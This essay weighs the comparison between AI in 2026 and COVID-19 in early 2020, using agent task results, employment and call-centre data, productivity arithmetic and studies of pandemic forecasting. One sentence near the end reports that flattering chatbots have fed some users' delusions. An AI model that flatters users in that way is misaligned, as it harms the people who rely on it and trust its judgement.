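The results vary widely by type of work. Agents succeeded on 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training, 35 percent that involved launching it, and 25 percent that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan* (2026), OpenAI also warned that part of the improvement may come from researchers choosing different tasks to delegate. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run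 checks* reports that some apparently completed tasks contained mistakes that took people a lot of work to correct.

OpenAI's researchers said they would give up a median of 40 percent of their team's headcount to keep the best agents for three months. If 60 people with agents are worth as much as 100 without, each person with agents is worth about 1.7 times as much, which is within the range of METR's survey answers about value.

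The results in finished models are smaller so far. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian report on the same figures, says that agents' working time rose from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day, about 11 times as much. On an index developed by the research group Epoch AI, OpenAI's frontier models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, only about 17 percent faster than Epoch's own estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. The two rates use different versions of the index and cover different periods. Much of what the agents did in October can't have reached a released model yet, so the 17 percent figure may well rise.

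### From the desk to the economy

Most firms report much smaller gains from AI than AI companies do. AlgeriaTech's *The Measurement Problem That Enterprises Are Finally Confronting* cites a PwC survey of 4,454 chief executives in which 12 percent said AI had both raised revenue and cut costs, while 56 percent said they were getting nothing out of it. It also cites a survey of 5,000 white-collar workers, two-thirds of whom said AI saved them between zero and two hours a week. Two hours is 5 percent of a full-time week, far less than the threefold speedup that METR's technical workers reported. These figures are also self-reported, but they suggest that the kind of experience that often makes AI transformation feel near is still uncommon.

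Employment data are mixed. The economist JC Punongbayan summarizes several recent studies in The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). In June 2026, Yale's Budget Lab found no clear relationship between AI use and changes in employment or unemployment in the United States, and the International Labour Organization concluded that AI had not displaced workers on a large scale. In August, Stanford researchers using payroll records found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen behind that of their peers in less exposed occupations, mainly because firms were hiring fewer young workers for the exposed jobs. The researchers called this an early, descriptive sign, not proof that AI was the cause.

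A Goldman Sachs report, described by 이윤구 (2026) in *신입사원·콜센터가 위험하다*, similarly found that job growth has slowed since late 2022 in the industries most exposed to AI, most clearly in Germany, Australia and the United States. ChatGPT came out then, but central banks were also raising interest rates sharply that year, so the timing alone doesn't show whether AI caused the slowdown.

Call centers offer a sharper test, because answering customers' questions is close to what chatbots do. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, puts global headcount 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak. In 70 quarterly readings since 2009, headcount was lower than a year earlier only in the last eight. In middle-income countries, call center jobs used to grow in step with other office jobs, but after ChatGPT's launch they stalled or declined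 while the others kept growing. A general economic slowdown would not explain that difference well. AI is a plausible cause, though the comparison doesn't rule out others, such as websites that let customers solve problems themselves.

The Philippines is an exception. Punongbayan reports that its contact center and business process firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025, a rise of about 3.7 percent, to reach 1.68 million. Rogelberg (2026), in *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor*, also found that overseas call centers were still growing. This growth can coexist with job losses elsewhere if companies are cutting some jobs in rich countries and moving others to cheaper countries. It also doesn't show that AI has had no effect in the Philippines, since firms might have hired more people without it.

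So far, the change is visible in a few occupations. It does not resemble the weeks after February 2020, and it is not yet anything like the loss of half of entry-level office jobs that Amodei predicted.

### How a gain shrinks on its way to output

A worker can triple her speed at one task while her employer's output hardly increases. In an example with invented numbers, an engineer works 40 hours a week and spends 15 of them writing code.

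If AI triples a programmer's speed at writing code, the 15 hours she spends on it each week become 5. The other 25 hours, which go to meetings, planning and helping customers, stay the same. A week's work now takes 30 hours, so she can do a third more in 40 hours. Even if writing code took no time, a week's work would still take 25 hours, so she could do at most 60 percent more.

Next she has to check what the AI wrote. If that takes 4 extra hours, a week's work takes 34 hours and her gain falls to about 18 percent. Checking can take a lot of time. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, cites data from 22,000 programmers. Their individual gains persisted, but review time, bugs and incidents all grew several times faster.

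Finally, her colleagues have to review her code before the team releases it. If they can review only 10 percent more code than before, the team can release only 10 percent more, and the rest waits.

| Step | Hours for the same work | Gain in output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Without AI | 40 | None |
| AI triples the speed of writing code | 30 | 33% |
| She checks the AI's code | 34 | 18% |
| Colleagues can review only 10% more | 34 | 10% |

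If only half of the firm's teams work this way, the firm's output rises by about 5 percent. The engineer still feels, correctly, that she writes code three times as fast.

The same arithmetic applies to a whole economy. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, argues that AI will make only 4.6 percent of tasks in the US economy more efficient (quoted in Fortune, 2025). If AI halved the time for every one of those tasks, the economy would save about 2.3 percent of its working time. Acemoglu and people like Shumer disagree mostly about the share of work that AI can help with, which is also the number most likely to change as agents take on longer tasks.

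Gains can rise quickly as AI speeds up a larger share of the work. Suppose AI could speed up 36 of the engineer's 40 hours by the same factor of three, reducing them to 12. If checking grew in proportion, to 9.6 hours, a week's work would take 25.6 hours and her gain would be 56 percent. If the AI also became reliable enough that she no longer had to check it, the same work would take 16 hours, and she could do two and a half times as much. A small effect today is therefore a poor guide to the effect of a system that covers more of the job and makes fewer mistakes.

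But the remaining bottlenecks matter more as everything else gets faster. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI expects this in its own research. The company says tasks that are hard to automate could take up a growing share of researchers' work, and computing power could become a tighter limit.

### Why the statistics can lag

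Even when a gain reaches output, national statistics may take a while to show it. Firms pay for software and training right away but often have to reorganize before they benefit. Acemoglu makes this point about technology in general, and earlier technologies such as electricity took decades to spread through factories.

Averages can also hide a large change in a small group. Suppose young workers in the most exposed occupations make up 2 percent of all workers, and AI cuts their employment by 15 percent. Total employment then falls by 0.3 percent, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations. Employers can often shrink a department without firing anyone, by not replacing people who leave. A 24-year-old who can't find a first job may go back to college instead, and then she doesn't count as unemployed.

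The data are also old by the time anyone reads them. The Stanford study used payroll records up to June 2026, and the Philippine figures describe 2025. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, so neither covers its effects. Someone who tries a new model in the autumn and someone who reads the latest employment study are judging AI by different generations of models, so they may disagree even if both are right.

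A lag in the data is a weak explanation for why AI's effects don't yet show up in the statistics unless the people who offer it can say which statistics will catch up and by when. The lack of a clear effect on total US employment in mid-2026 counts against claims that AI should already have caused mass unemployment. It helps much less in choosing between forecasts of very large change by 2031 and by 2050, because people who hold either view could have expected roughly the same numbers this year. Hiring of young workers and call center headcounts should move sooner than total employment, so they are better early indicators.

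## What forecasters got right and wrong about COVID-19 in early 2020

Official figures also lagged behind events in early 2020. Many dated forecasts from that time survive, with probabilities attached, and they suggest that specialists recognized the danger fairly early but kept underestimating the numbers. People who compare AI with February 2020 tend to remember it instead as a month when a few people saw what was coming and nearly everyone else missed it.

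### From January to March

On January 23, 2020, China locked down Wuhan, a city of 11 million people. By January 27, the World Health Organization (WHO) had counted 2,798 confirmed cases worldwide, and on January 30 it declared an international emergency. On February 2, The New York Times reported that many leading infectious disease experts thought a pandemic was likely. On February 10, *Vastly underestimated* (Gale, 2020) reported that modelers in London expected the virus to have infected at least 500,000 people in Wuhan by the outbreak's peak there.

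Investors were calmer: US stocks reached a record high on February 12 and didn't fall steeply until March, according to *A Failure, But Not Of Prediction*, an April 2020 post on the blog Slate Star Codex. On February 25, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) warned Americans that disruption to everyday life might be severe. Italy locked down nationwide on March 10, WHO called the outbreak a pandemic on March 11, and the United States declared a national emergency on March 13. By March 19, WHO's count of confirmed cases had passed 200,000. Specialists had therefore been warning in public for about five weeks before most Americans changed how they lived.

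### How well the specialists forecast

In *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*, McAndrew and Reich (2022) describe surveying experts in infectious disease modeling 13 times between mid-February and mid-May 2020. In total, 41 experts took part, with about 19 in each survey. McAndrew and Reich averaged their answers into one group forecast.

At the start of each week, the experts predicted how many cases the United States would have confirmed by the week's end. In the first four surveys, the group's median forecast was on average 51 percent too low. In the other nine, it was off by an average of 2.5 percent, although overestimates and underestimates partly cancel out in that figure. The experts began to get weekly feedback on March 9, which probably helped, but the task also became easier. US cases were doubling about every three days in March, while in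 one week of May they rose by only 15 percent.

The experts also gave 90 percent intervals, ranges that should contain the answer nine times out of ten. The group's intervals contained the answer all thirteen times. McAndrew and Reich suspect the intervals were too wide, but if the weekly results were independent, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would also get thirteen out of thirteen about a quarter of the time.

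The experts' long-range forecasts of US deaths were too low, but they thought very high death tolls were plausible. In mid-March, when fewer than 100 Americans had died, they gave a 66 percent chance of more than 100,000 deaths by the end of the year and about a 45 percent chance of more than 250,000. Their forecasts across five surveys ranged from 150,000 to a little over 250,000. The eventual count was 336,802, which was within all five forecast intervals. A model that the federal government used in late March predicted 81,000 deaths and an end to the outbreak by early August.

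In early March 2020, experts' estimates of how many Americans were already infected were even less accurate than their forecasts. Most of the models that researchers ran a year later put the number at 100 to 1,000 times what the experts had estimated.

*How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* (Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter, 2021) compared forecasts from 140 British experts, mostly statisticians, modelers, clinicians and epidemiologists, with those from 2,086 other British adults. In April 2020, each person answered four questions, giving for each a best guess and a range they thought had a 75 percent chance of containing the answer.

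| Question | Experts' median | Laypeople's median | Outcome | Experts whose range held it | Laypeople whose range held it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UK deaths by end of 2020 | 30,000 | 20,000 | 75,346 | 36% | 10% |
| UK infections by end of 2020 | 4 million | 250,000 | 6.4 million | 40% | 8% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, worldwide | 10 | 50 | 4.55 | 42% | 10% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 9.5 | 40 | 11.8 | 57% | 20% |

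In April 2020, the typical layperson expected COVID-19 to infect far fewer people than it did, and to kill a much larger share of them. Someone could therefore be very frightened of the virus and still greatly underestimate how far it would spread. The two errors partly canceled out, so laypeople's estimates of total deaths were not that much worse than the experts'.

The last two columns are weaker evidence of severe overconfidence than they look. Although 75 percent of the ranges should have held the answer, forecasts of the same number can all be right or wrong together. This problem came up in a discussion of another survey. *A quick and crude comparison of epidemiological expert forecasts versus Metaculus forecasts* describes a March question on which 18 experts predicted an average of 20,000 US cases and the count reached 122,653. Only 3 of the 18 had that number inside their 80 percent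 ranges, and the post originally stated that about 14 should have. A reader objected that if everyone sensibly guesses that a 100-sided die will land between 10 and 90, they will all be right or all be wrong.

The same applies to the British survey, because the experts had all seen the same data. Recchia and colleagues also calculated the number of infections by dividing deaths by the estimated UK death rate, so at most three of the four outcomes were independent. Still, most experts missed on three of the four questions, and their guesses were too low on some and too high on another, which suggests that many of their ranges were too narrow.

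### The superforecasters' 3 percent

Superforecasters, generalists selected for accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, were also too optimistic. On February 20, a group of them gave a 3 percent chance that WHO would report more than 200,000 cases a month later. Two weeks after making that forecast, they saw no reason to revise it, according to the Winton Centre for Risk and Evidence Communication's *New blog*.

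The public version of the question, Good Judgment Open's *How many total cases of Wuhan coronavirus (2019-nCoV) will have been reported* (2020), asked for WHO's cumulative worldwide total as of March 20. Forecasters divided their probability among five ranges, from "less than 10,000" to "more than 200,000." They were predicting confirmed cases, which depend on how much countries test, rather than total infections.

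By March 12 the count was 125,288. The next day, *Superforecaster Fridays* (2020), published by the consultancy Eurasia Group, reported that the superforecasters had raised their probability for the top range, but only to 13 percent, with 86 percent on a total between 100,000 and 200,000. Eurasia Group noted that the count had risen by about 7,000 in a day and by 5,000 the day before. It said that at that rate the total would reach around 190,000 by March 20, although faster spread and more testing could easily push it higher.

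Very little acceleration was needed. If the daily increase had started at 7,000 and grown by 10 percent a day, the total would have reached about 213,000 by March 20.

One miss is weak evidence that the superforecasters are badly calibrated, but their staying at 3 percent for two weeks while the virus spread through Italy is harder to excuse. The question writers seem to have had similar expectations. On February 21, Good Judgment Open asked in *How many fatalities caused by the Wuhan coronavirus (COVID-19) will the World* (2020) how many deaths WHO would report by June 1. The correct answer was "more than 5,500," and deaths worldwide passed that number by March 15, eleven weeks before the deadline.

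Philip Tetlock, whose research identified the superforecasters, thought generalists did better later. Penn Today quotes him as saying that experts had been very good at warning of the basic danger but might be less skilled at following the crisis as it changed.

Metaculus, an online platform that combines forecasts from anyone who signs up, provides some evidence for this. From late April it gave its users 30 hours to answer the same questions as McAndrew and Reich's experts. Metaculus graded the probability forecasts on four questions with the Brier score, which is based on the squared gap between a forecast and what happened, so zero is perfect. Its users averaged 0.30 and the experts 0.66. Metaculus left out a fifth question, on which its users had done worse than the experts, because the wording was ambiguous.

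Another four questions had numerical answers. The users' median was off by an average of 11.2 percent and the experts' by 25.8 percent, but most of that gap comes from one question, about daily cases in Georgia. The experts' answer, 1,044, was their forecast for a scenario in which the state kept loosening its restrictions. McAndrew and Reich judged that Georgia came closer to the other scenario, for which the experts had forecast 487. The true figure was 659. Without the Georgia question, the average error is 12.8 percent for the users and 14.9 percent for the experts, and the experts were closer on two of the remaining three questions.

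So the generalists were probably more accurate on short-range questions in the spring. That doesn't help much in judging February, when the two groups had not yet answered the same questions.

### Why people underestimate doubling

A quantity that grows exponentially multiplies by the same factor in each period, but people tend to picture it growing by the same amount each time. Psychologists call this error exponential growth bias.

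In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (2020), Lammers, Crusius and Gast tested for this bias among Americans in the second half of March 2020. In their first study, participants estimated how many US cases there had been on each of the past five days. The average answers formed almost a straight line. They were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and they understated the growth over the period by 45.7 percent. Participants were recalling the past week, so the bias distorts memories as well as forecasts.

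In the second study, some participants first read a three-sentence warning that many people make this mistake and that US cases were doubling every three days. Their estimates improved but were still off. In the third, everyone learned the current number of cases and the doubling time, then predicted the number 15 days later. Five doublings in that time would multiply the starting number by 32. People who worked through the period in three-day steps gave final answers 2.7 times as high as those of people who guessed in one go. In both studies, the people who got help also supported social distancing more.

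Knowing that the bias exists doesn't seem to be enough to avoid it. In *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, Schonger and Sele (2020) described a country with 974 infections to 459 Swiss students. They told one group that infections would grow by 26 percent a day and asked how many there would be after 30 days. The correct answer is about a million. The group's median guess was 15,000, much closer to the 8,600 you get by adding the first day's increase 30 times.

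Of the students in this group, 90 percent guessed too low. Yet 83 percent said that other people's guesses would be too low, so at least 73 percent expected this error from others and made it themselves. A second group heard that infections would double every three days, which is the same growth rate. Their median guess was 256,000, and 67 percent guessed too low. When Schonger and Sele instead asked how long it would take to reach a million infections, the median answer was 30 days, which is correct.

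Altman thought his colleagues had recognized the pandemic early because they worked with exponential growth. The Swiss students were not studying science or engineering, so their results are not a direct test of his explanation. But Lammers and colleagues cite earlier experiments that found the same bias in people with mathematical training or experience with growth processes. If OpenAI's researchers did better, it may have been because they looked up the case numbers every day and did the arithmetic.

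People can also make the opposite mistake of assuming exponential growth will continue for too long. An epidemic stops doubling when it runs out of people to infect or when people change their behavior, and an exponential forecast that continues past that point can miss by more than a linear one.

### Sensing a large change and misjudging it

By April 2020 the pandemic was clearly a major event, but its effects on society were still uncertain, and psychologists were among the people journalists asked about them. Hutcherson, Sharpinskyi and colleagues, in *On the Accuracy, Media Representation, and Public Perception of Psychological Scientists' Judgments*, collected 719 statements that psychologists made to the press that spring. The psychologists gave no justification for 47 percent of these statements. When they did give one, they usually pointed to current events, such as people hoarding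 toilet paper, and cited research only about a fifth of the time.

Hutcherson and colleagues then asked 717 scientists, most of them psychologists, to predict how various aspects of American life would change, and checked the answers against national surveys and official statistics. Six months later, the scientists had been right about the direction of change 50.5 percent of the time, about as often as a coin flip would be. Most correctly expected more depression (89 percent) and more political polarization (73 percent), but they overestimated the size of both changes. Only 17 percent were right about loneliness and 13 percent about life satisfaction. After a year, their accuracy was 35.1 percent, though there was data on only five topics. A sample of 394 ordinary Americans was about as accurate as the scientists at six months.

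The comparison is a little unfair to the scientists because it starts in April. If loneliness jumped in March and then eased, a scientist who expected the pandemic to make people lonelier could have been right about its initial effect but wrong about the six months after April. But in the autumn, another group of scientists estimated how things had changed over the previous half year, and even with hindsight they got the direction right only 51.9 percent of the time.

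These forecasters were right, or nearly right, about the size of the event, and many had studied isolation and stress for years, but they still couldn't predict which parts of life it would make better or worse. Anyone who senses that a large change is coming needs separate evidence about what it will change.

### Who saw it early

Some online communities have a reputation for having seen the pandemic coming, including LessWrong, a forum about reasoning that is also popular with people who worry about AI. In *On "armchair epidemiology"*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson responded to an article urging people to trust only official sources such as the CDC. He called this advice the opposite of what the previous two months had taught.

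Some forecasters warned of the virus early. In late January, *Concerning the Recent 2019-Novel Coronavirus Outbreak*, a post on a forum for effective altruists based on several hours of research, put the chance of more than 50 million deaths within a year at over 2 percent. The virus killed far fewer people than that in its first year, which is consistent with a forecast that so many deaths were possible but unlikely.

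A critic who later checked the dates found little sign that LessWrong had been ahead of the authorities. Its most prominent call to prepare appeared on February 28. The CDC had given its warning three days earlier, and Canada's health minister had already told people to stock up on food and medicine. By then the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, had also fallen by about 7.5 percent. Even in late January, 37 percent of Americans told pollsters they were very concerned about the virus spreading in the US.

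LessWrong readers reply that they changed their plans weeks before their friends and coworkers did, and that in early March many people were still saying the flu was worse. Both sides may be right, since someone could have reacted later than the CDC but well before their coworkers. Nobody surveyed LessWrong's members at the time, so there is no good way to compare them with the public. One member reported a 700 percent gain from betting that the market would fall, but people who lose such bets are less likely to post about them.

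David Manheim's *A Personal (Interim) COVID-19 Postmortem* (2020) describes how he underestimated the virus although he had studied pandemics for years. He stuck to the base rate for too long, trusted the CDC, and assumed that Good Judgment's forecasts were better than his own. He says he was slower to recognize the threat than most of the LessWrong community, and that the epidemiologists he followed on Twitter were slower still. This is some evidence in LessWrong's favor. But Manheim also thinks that staying with the base rate is usually right, and he asked his readers how to tell when it isn't.

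Even a frank account like this depends on memory. Manheim recalls saying in January that people should be very concerned. He did write that in the message he links to, but he also advised officials not to damage their credibility by raising false alarms. Altman told the story of his night walk six years later, when he already knew the outcome.

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander, who wrote the Slate Star Codex post, has a different explanation for the early warnings. He argues that the people who gave them were more willing to act on a 10 or 20 percent chance of disaster, which is a separate skill from forecasting. He doubts that they thought a disaster more likely than anyone else did. His best example is the journalist Kelsey Piper, who wrote on February 6 that the virus probably wouldn't become a nightmare pandemic but still might, and urged people to stock up on supplies. For most of the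 others, Alexander's explanation is a guess, because he has no record of the probabilities they had in mind.

Alexander also gives an example that makes it harder to treat the early warners as prophets. In February 2020 the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci told people they had a civic duty to prepare. In 2014 she had given a very similar warning about Ebola, quoting a CDC projection of a million cases by the end of that year. There were about 30,000. Alexander doesn't count this as a failure, because warnings like hers may have helped contain the outbreak and because she had said only that a catastrophe was possible. Both points are reasonable, but they make it very hard to count any warning as wrong.

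Professional forecasts of the Ebola outbreak also tended to be too high. Recchia and colleagues cite a review in which only 37 percent of published predictions came within 50 percent of the true number of deaths. Four of the seven predictions that the reviewers classed as best cases were still higher than the actual toll.

To judge the people who warned early about COVID-19, we would need to know how they reacted to every other outbreak of recent decades, such as SARS, swine flu, Ebola and Zika. Suppose one group warns about 90 percent of the outbreaks that become global disasters and 30 percent of those that don't. Its warnings have a likelihood ratio of 3, so if one outbreak in twenty becomes a disaster, a warning raises the probability from 5 percent to about 14 percent. A second group warns about 90 percent of both kinds, so its ratio is 1 and its warnings leave the probability at 5 percent.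 Both groups would probably have warned early about COVID-19. Nobody seems to have counted the false alarms that would distinguish them, whether for LessWrong, Altman's colleagues or anyone else who reports having been early.

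## Where the pandemic comparison fits AI and where it fails

A count of false alarms would show how far to trust early warnings about outbreaks. It would help in judging warnings about AI only to the extent that AI behaves like an outbreak, which it does much more in some ways than in others. Some differences affect when a change would come, and others how large it would be.

| Feature | COVID-19 in early 2020 | AI in 2026 | Does AI match? | Bears on |
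| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What grows | The number of infected people | What models can do, and how many people use them | Differs | Scale |
| How fast | Doubling about every 3 days | Time horizon doubling every 4 to 7 months | Differs | Timing |
| What links growth to harm or change | A fairly steady share of infected people die | No known ratio | Differs | Both |
| Who can opt out | Almost nobody | People can avoid using AI, but not all of its effects | Partly matches | Scale |
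| How institutions respond | Lockdowns within weeks | Slow adoption, but fast reactions to attacks | Partly matches | Timing |
| What stops the growth | Changed behavior, then immunity | Perhaps regulation, cost or a technical limit | Unknown | Both |
| Whether normal life returns | Mostly, within a few years | Nobody has seen the other side | Unknown | Scale |

### How fast each one grows

In Shumer's telling, the world took three weeks to change. US cases were doubling every three days in March 2020, which is fast enough to multiply them by 128 in three weeks. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Erik Brynjolfsson*, the economist remembers being scared in early March by a couple of dozen cases, because they were doubling every two or three days. In three weeks, 24 cases grow to about 3,000 if they double every three days and almost 35,000 if they double every two.

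One published estimate has METR's time horizon doubling every 128 days. At that rate, seven doublings take 896 days, or about two and a half years, which is 43 times as long as the virus took. Weeks, in *Fact checking AI claims*, gives a doubling time of roughly seven months, which would stretch seven doublings to just over four years.

At the faster of these rates, the length of the tasks a model can finish grows by about 12 percent in three weeks, which most users wouldn't notice. They notice when a company releases a new model and several months of growth reach them at once. This may be partly why a fairly steady trend can feel like the days just before a lockdown.

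If the trend held, models would take two and a half years to go from finishing one-hour tasks half the time to finishing 128-hour tasks, or about three working weeks of work, half the time. This is not a forecast of when society will change, because an employer who can easily check the results might hand over a lot of work long before then, while one who needs 99 successes in 100 might wait until well afterwards.

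### From growth to change

Infections were tied to harm much more closely than AI capabilities are to changes in work. The share of infected people who died was steady enough that 128 times as many infections meant very roughly 128 times as many deaths a few weeks later. Nobody has a similar ratio between the length of tasks AI can finish and its effect on a workplace. A model that could finish tasks 128 times as long might change an office completely or hardly at all.

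Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* explains why some people regard AI as a "normal technology" whose effects will take decades. They think each advance has to go through four stages: researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, people choose to use the products, and finally organizations and laws change to fit. Time horizons mostly reflect the first stage.

The article contrasts this view with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI far more capable than people emerges inside a research lab. The two sides disagree about whether AI needs contact with real work to keep improving. The pandemic comparison doesn't help settle this, because a virus doesn't depend on customers adopting it. If AI doesn't need that contact, slow adoption won't limit what models can do, although it may still limit what changes in a hospital or a bank.

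Weeks, who writes about how AI is changing work, argues that COVID-19 forced every country to respond at once, whereas AI adoption moves at the pace of large organizations. She thinks even leading firms need 18 to 36 months to transform themselves. One of her examples is Morgan Stanley, which began piloting an assistant for its financial advisors in 2021 and finished the rollout, with GPT-4, in 2023. GPT-4 didn't exist when the pilot began, so the bank's slowness probably explains only part of those two years.

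Weeks also gives estimates by industry, which she attributes to the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Software and customer service would change in 12 to 24 months, finance and legal research in three to five years, and healthcare and education in five to ten years or more. These estimates are closer to Shumer's than her tone suggests, since the first two groups fall within the range of one to five years that he reported. The two disagree more about healthcare, about whether the change could come in less than a year, and about how much of each job AI will take over. Weeks says most roles are nowhere near being replaced, even in the industries that would change fastest.

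If a firm waits for the 128-fold increase before it starts to reorganize, and then takes 18 to 36 months, it finishes about four to five and a half years from now. If it starts today, much of the reorganizing happens during the wait. So adoption can delay the impact by almost nothing or by several years, even if everyone agrees on the capability trend.

*"Something Big Is Happening" Is Worth Reading, Not Swallowing Whole*, another reply to Shumer, attributes the delay to the need for somebody to sign off on the work, accept liability for it, retrain the staff and persuade nervous clients. These obstacles don't shrink exponentially just because a benchmark improves. It adds that software is an unusually easy case because an AI can check code by running it, but can't test a contract or a diagnosis that way. For nearly a decade people have expected AI to replace radiologists, but the number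 of radiologists has grown.

This is a good argument about existing organizations, but a new company has no old habits to change. Tobi Lütke, Shopify's chief executive, predicted that every business would be up for grabs in 2026. Altman was less sure, according to The Next Web's *Sam Altman says AI still has not had its iPhone moment*. He thought many software businesses were up for grabs, but not all businesses, because customers keep buying from the same company. He now expects the transition to be "smoother and slower," though he didn't say how slow.

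How people use a technology can also be hard to predict from the technology itself. AI as Normal Technology, a newsletter that defends the gradual view, points out that most observers did not expect AI companions or the delusions some users develop with flattering chatbots. A forecast of office work would have missed both of these effects on daily life.

### Who can stay out of it

Almost anyone could catch COVID, so it made sense to warn everyone. Coogan, in *AI Is Not Covid*, an op-ed for the technology show TBPN, argues that AI affects people much less evenly. A surgeon he knows might pay less for booking software, but patients still want him to operate, and parents aren't ready to leave their children with a robot. One of Coogan's readers called AI a "reverse COVID" because the people in least danger are those who work with their hands and face to face, the same people who often couldn't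 stay at home in 2020.

Chilson and Frazier object that AI isn't an epidemic to "hunker down and wait out," because people direct it. They think Shumer's essay contradicts itself by describing a future shaped by a few hundred researchers and then saying that anyone can build an app in plain English. They mention a father who used Google's Gemini to research his son's fatal illness and found experts who could help, and a journalist who saves ten hours of routine work a week.

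These are real differences from a virus, which nobody chooses to use. But people can be affected by AI without choosing to use it. A translator who refuses to use it can still lose clients to a cheaper service. Chilson and Frazier also complain that mentioning a pandemic that killed millions will frighten people and push legislators to restrict AI. That may be a reason not to make the comparison in public, but it doesn't affect whether the comparison is accurate.

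Security is the area where people have the least choice about whether AI affects them. A pensioner who has never used a chatbot still depends on the computers that pay her pension. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Chief Warns of AI Ransomware Threat to UK Critical Infrastructure* quotes Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), as saying everyone would feel AI's impact "whether you and your organization choose to harness it or not."

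### What might bend the curve

Coogan also objects that infections follow a logistic curve, which looks exponential at first and then flattens as it approaches a ceiling. There are only 8 billion people, and if cases doubled every three days, a single case would spread to all of them in about 99 days. AI has more room to grow because, he estimates, it uses less than 1 percent of humanity's energy, and humanity uses a tiny fraction of the sun's. He still expects daily life to change in a series of S-shaped steps, with bottlenecks and time to adjust between them.

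*Conflating Convenience with Correctness*, an essay on early COVID models, notes that anyone could fit an exponential curve to the first recorded infections, as people did to website visits during the internet bubble of 1999. Unsustainable growth will stop, but the reasons differ from case to case.

Neither argument weakens Shumer's case much unless the critic also says where AI's abilities will level off. COVID-19 did level off, but only after it had killed millions of people and closed schools around the world. If AI levels off at the ability of a good junior lawyer, the legal profession will still change a great deal, but it may barely change if AI stops just short of that. The early part of the curve gives very little information about where the leveling off will happen.

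Infections also slowed long before the virus ran out of people to infect, partly because people reacted to the news. By May 2020, confirmed US cases were taking about five weeks to double, up from three days. One forecaster had expected countries without lockdowns to do far worse than countries with them, but the gap was smaller than he predicted. People who read about crowded hospitals, or who knew someone with the virus, had started staying home without an order. He realized he had been imagining that people would keep going to restaurants even when hospitals were full.

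It isn't obvious what would act as the brake on AI. Governments could restrict it, and the pressure on legislators that worries Chilson and Frazier is a sign that this brake exists. Companies could hold models back. Altman said in August that OpenAI would have to decide when to delay development, and The Next Web reported that the company had already slowed a model called Astra. Customers could also insist on dealing with a person.

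Some reactions to AI would speed up its adoption. People who feared the virus stayed home to protect themselves, which slowed its spread almost automatically. A firm that fears AI may adopt it sooner because it expects its rivals to do so. Montana has passed a law that limits restrictions on residents' use of AI, and other states are considering similar bills. Overall, reactions to AI could speed up the change or slow it down, and the effect could easily differ between software and medicine.

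Still, the forecaster's mistake of assuming that restaurants would stay full is useful for checking AI forecasts. A forecast makes the same mistake if it has AI eliminating half of entry-level office jobs in a few years while voters, courts and customers carry on as usual. So does a forecast in which AI can do most office work cheaply and reliably for a decade but hardly any firm uses it.

### Whether life returns to normal

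Most pandemic restrictions ended within two or three years. In *A.I.'s pandemic moment*, Read observes that the world afterwards was different, and he thinks worse, but still recognizable. He suspects that the comparison caught on because people had used AI for a while and no longer expected it to be either salvation or a fraud. By comparing AI to an event they had all lived through, they were predicting severe social and economic disruption rather than the end of the world.

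That describes some of the people who made the comparison in February 2026. It fits Shumer less well, since he expected something much bigger than COVID, and it doesn't fit Jurkovic's letter in November at all. People can use the same comparison for a few hard years and for possible extinction, so a forecaster can learn very little about scale from it.

AI's effects could also be larger than a virus's because they could last longer. A wave of infections recedes, but a model that has learned to do a bookkeeper's work will still be able to do it years later. Suppose a pandemic reduces a country's output by 10 percent for one year, and AI permanently reduces a group of workers' income by 2 percent. After five years, the workers have lost 10 percent of a year's income, matching the country's loss as a share of a year's output, and their losses continue. If they find better jobs, the lasting effect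 could instead be a gain. Nobody knows yet which will happen, and the years after 2020 don't settle it, because very few jobs were lost to automation then.

### The case for the comparison

Defenders of the comparison can say that most of these differences miss its point. Shumer was writing about recognition, at the stage when a warning "seems overblown" to almost everyone who hears it. He had conceded that adoption would take time. He also had a reason to think the public was behind, because many people were judging AI by free versions that he said were over a year old.

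This is the best reading of his essay, and it was more persuasive in February 2026 than it is now. By November 30, as Vanguard's *World at AI 'tipping point', UK PM warns* (2026) reports, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, was telling members of parliament that the world was at a "tipping point" with AI. The gap in recognition in 2020 was also smaller than people remember, since many Americans were already worried in January. Such a gap affects how well people prepare for a change but doesn't determine how soon the change arrives.

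Defenders can also point out that software spreads faster than machinery because nobody has to build a factory to get it. According to Forbes India's *Sam Altman*, ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users a little over three years after its release. That is about a tenth of humanity. But many of them use it lightly. Weeks cites a survey in which only 14 percent of workers used generative AI every day.

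Light use of AI could turn into heavy use quickly. Altman compares the present to the years before the iPhone, when most of the parts for a good smartphone existed but nobody had put them together. If he is right that AI mainly lacks a good product, one release could change how hundreds of millions of people work, because they already have accounts. People usually take his remark as a reason to expect delay, but it is also a reason to think the delay could end abruptly.

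The comparison fits cyberattacks best. On the night of November 26, 2026, attackers hit Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which took some online services down as a precaution. Burnham said the speed and nature of the attack indicated the use of AI tools. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026) cautions that the investigation was unfinished, and reports that benefit and pension payments continued as normal.

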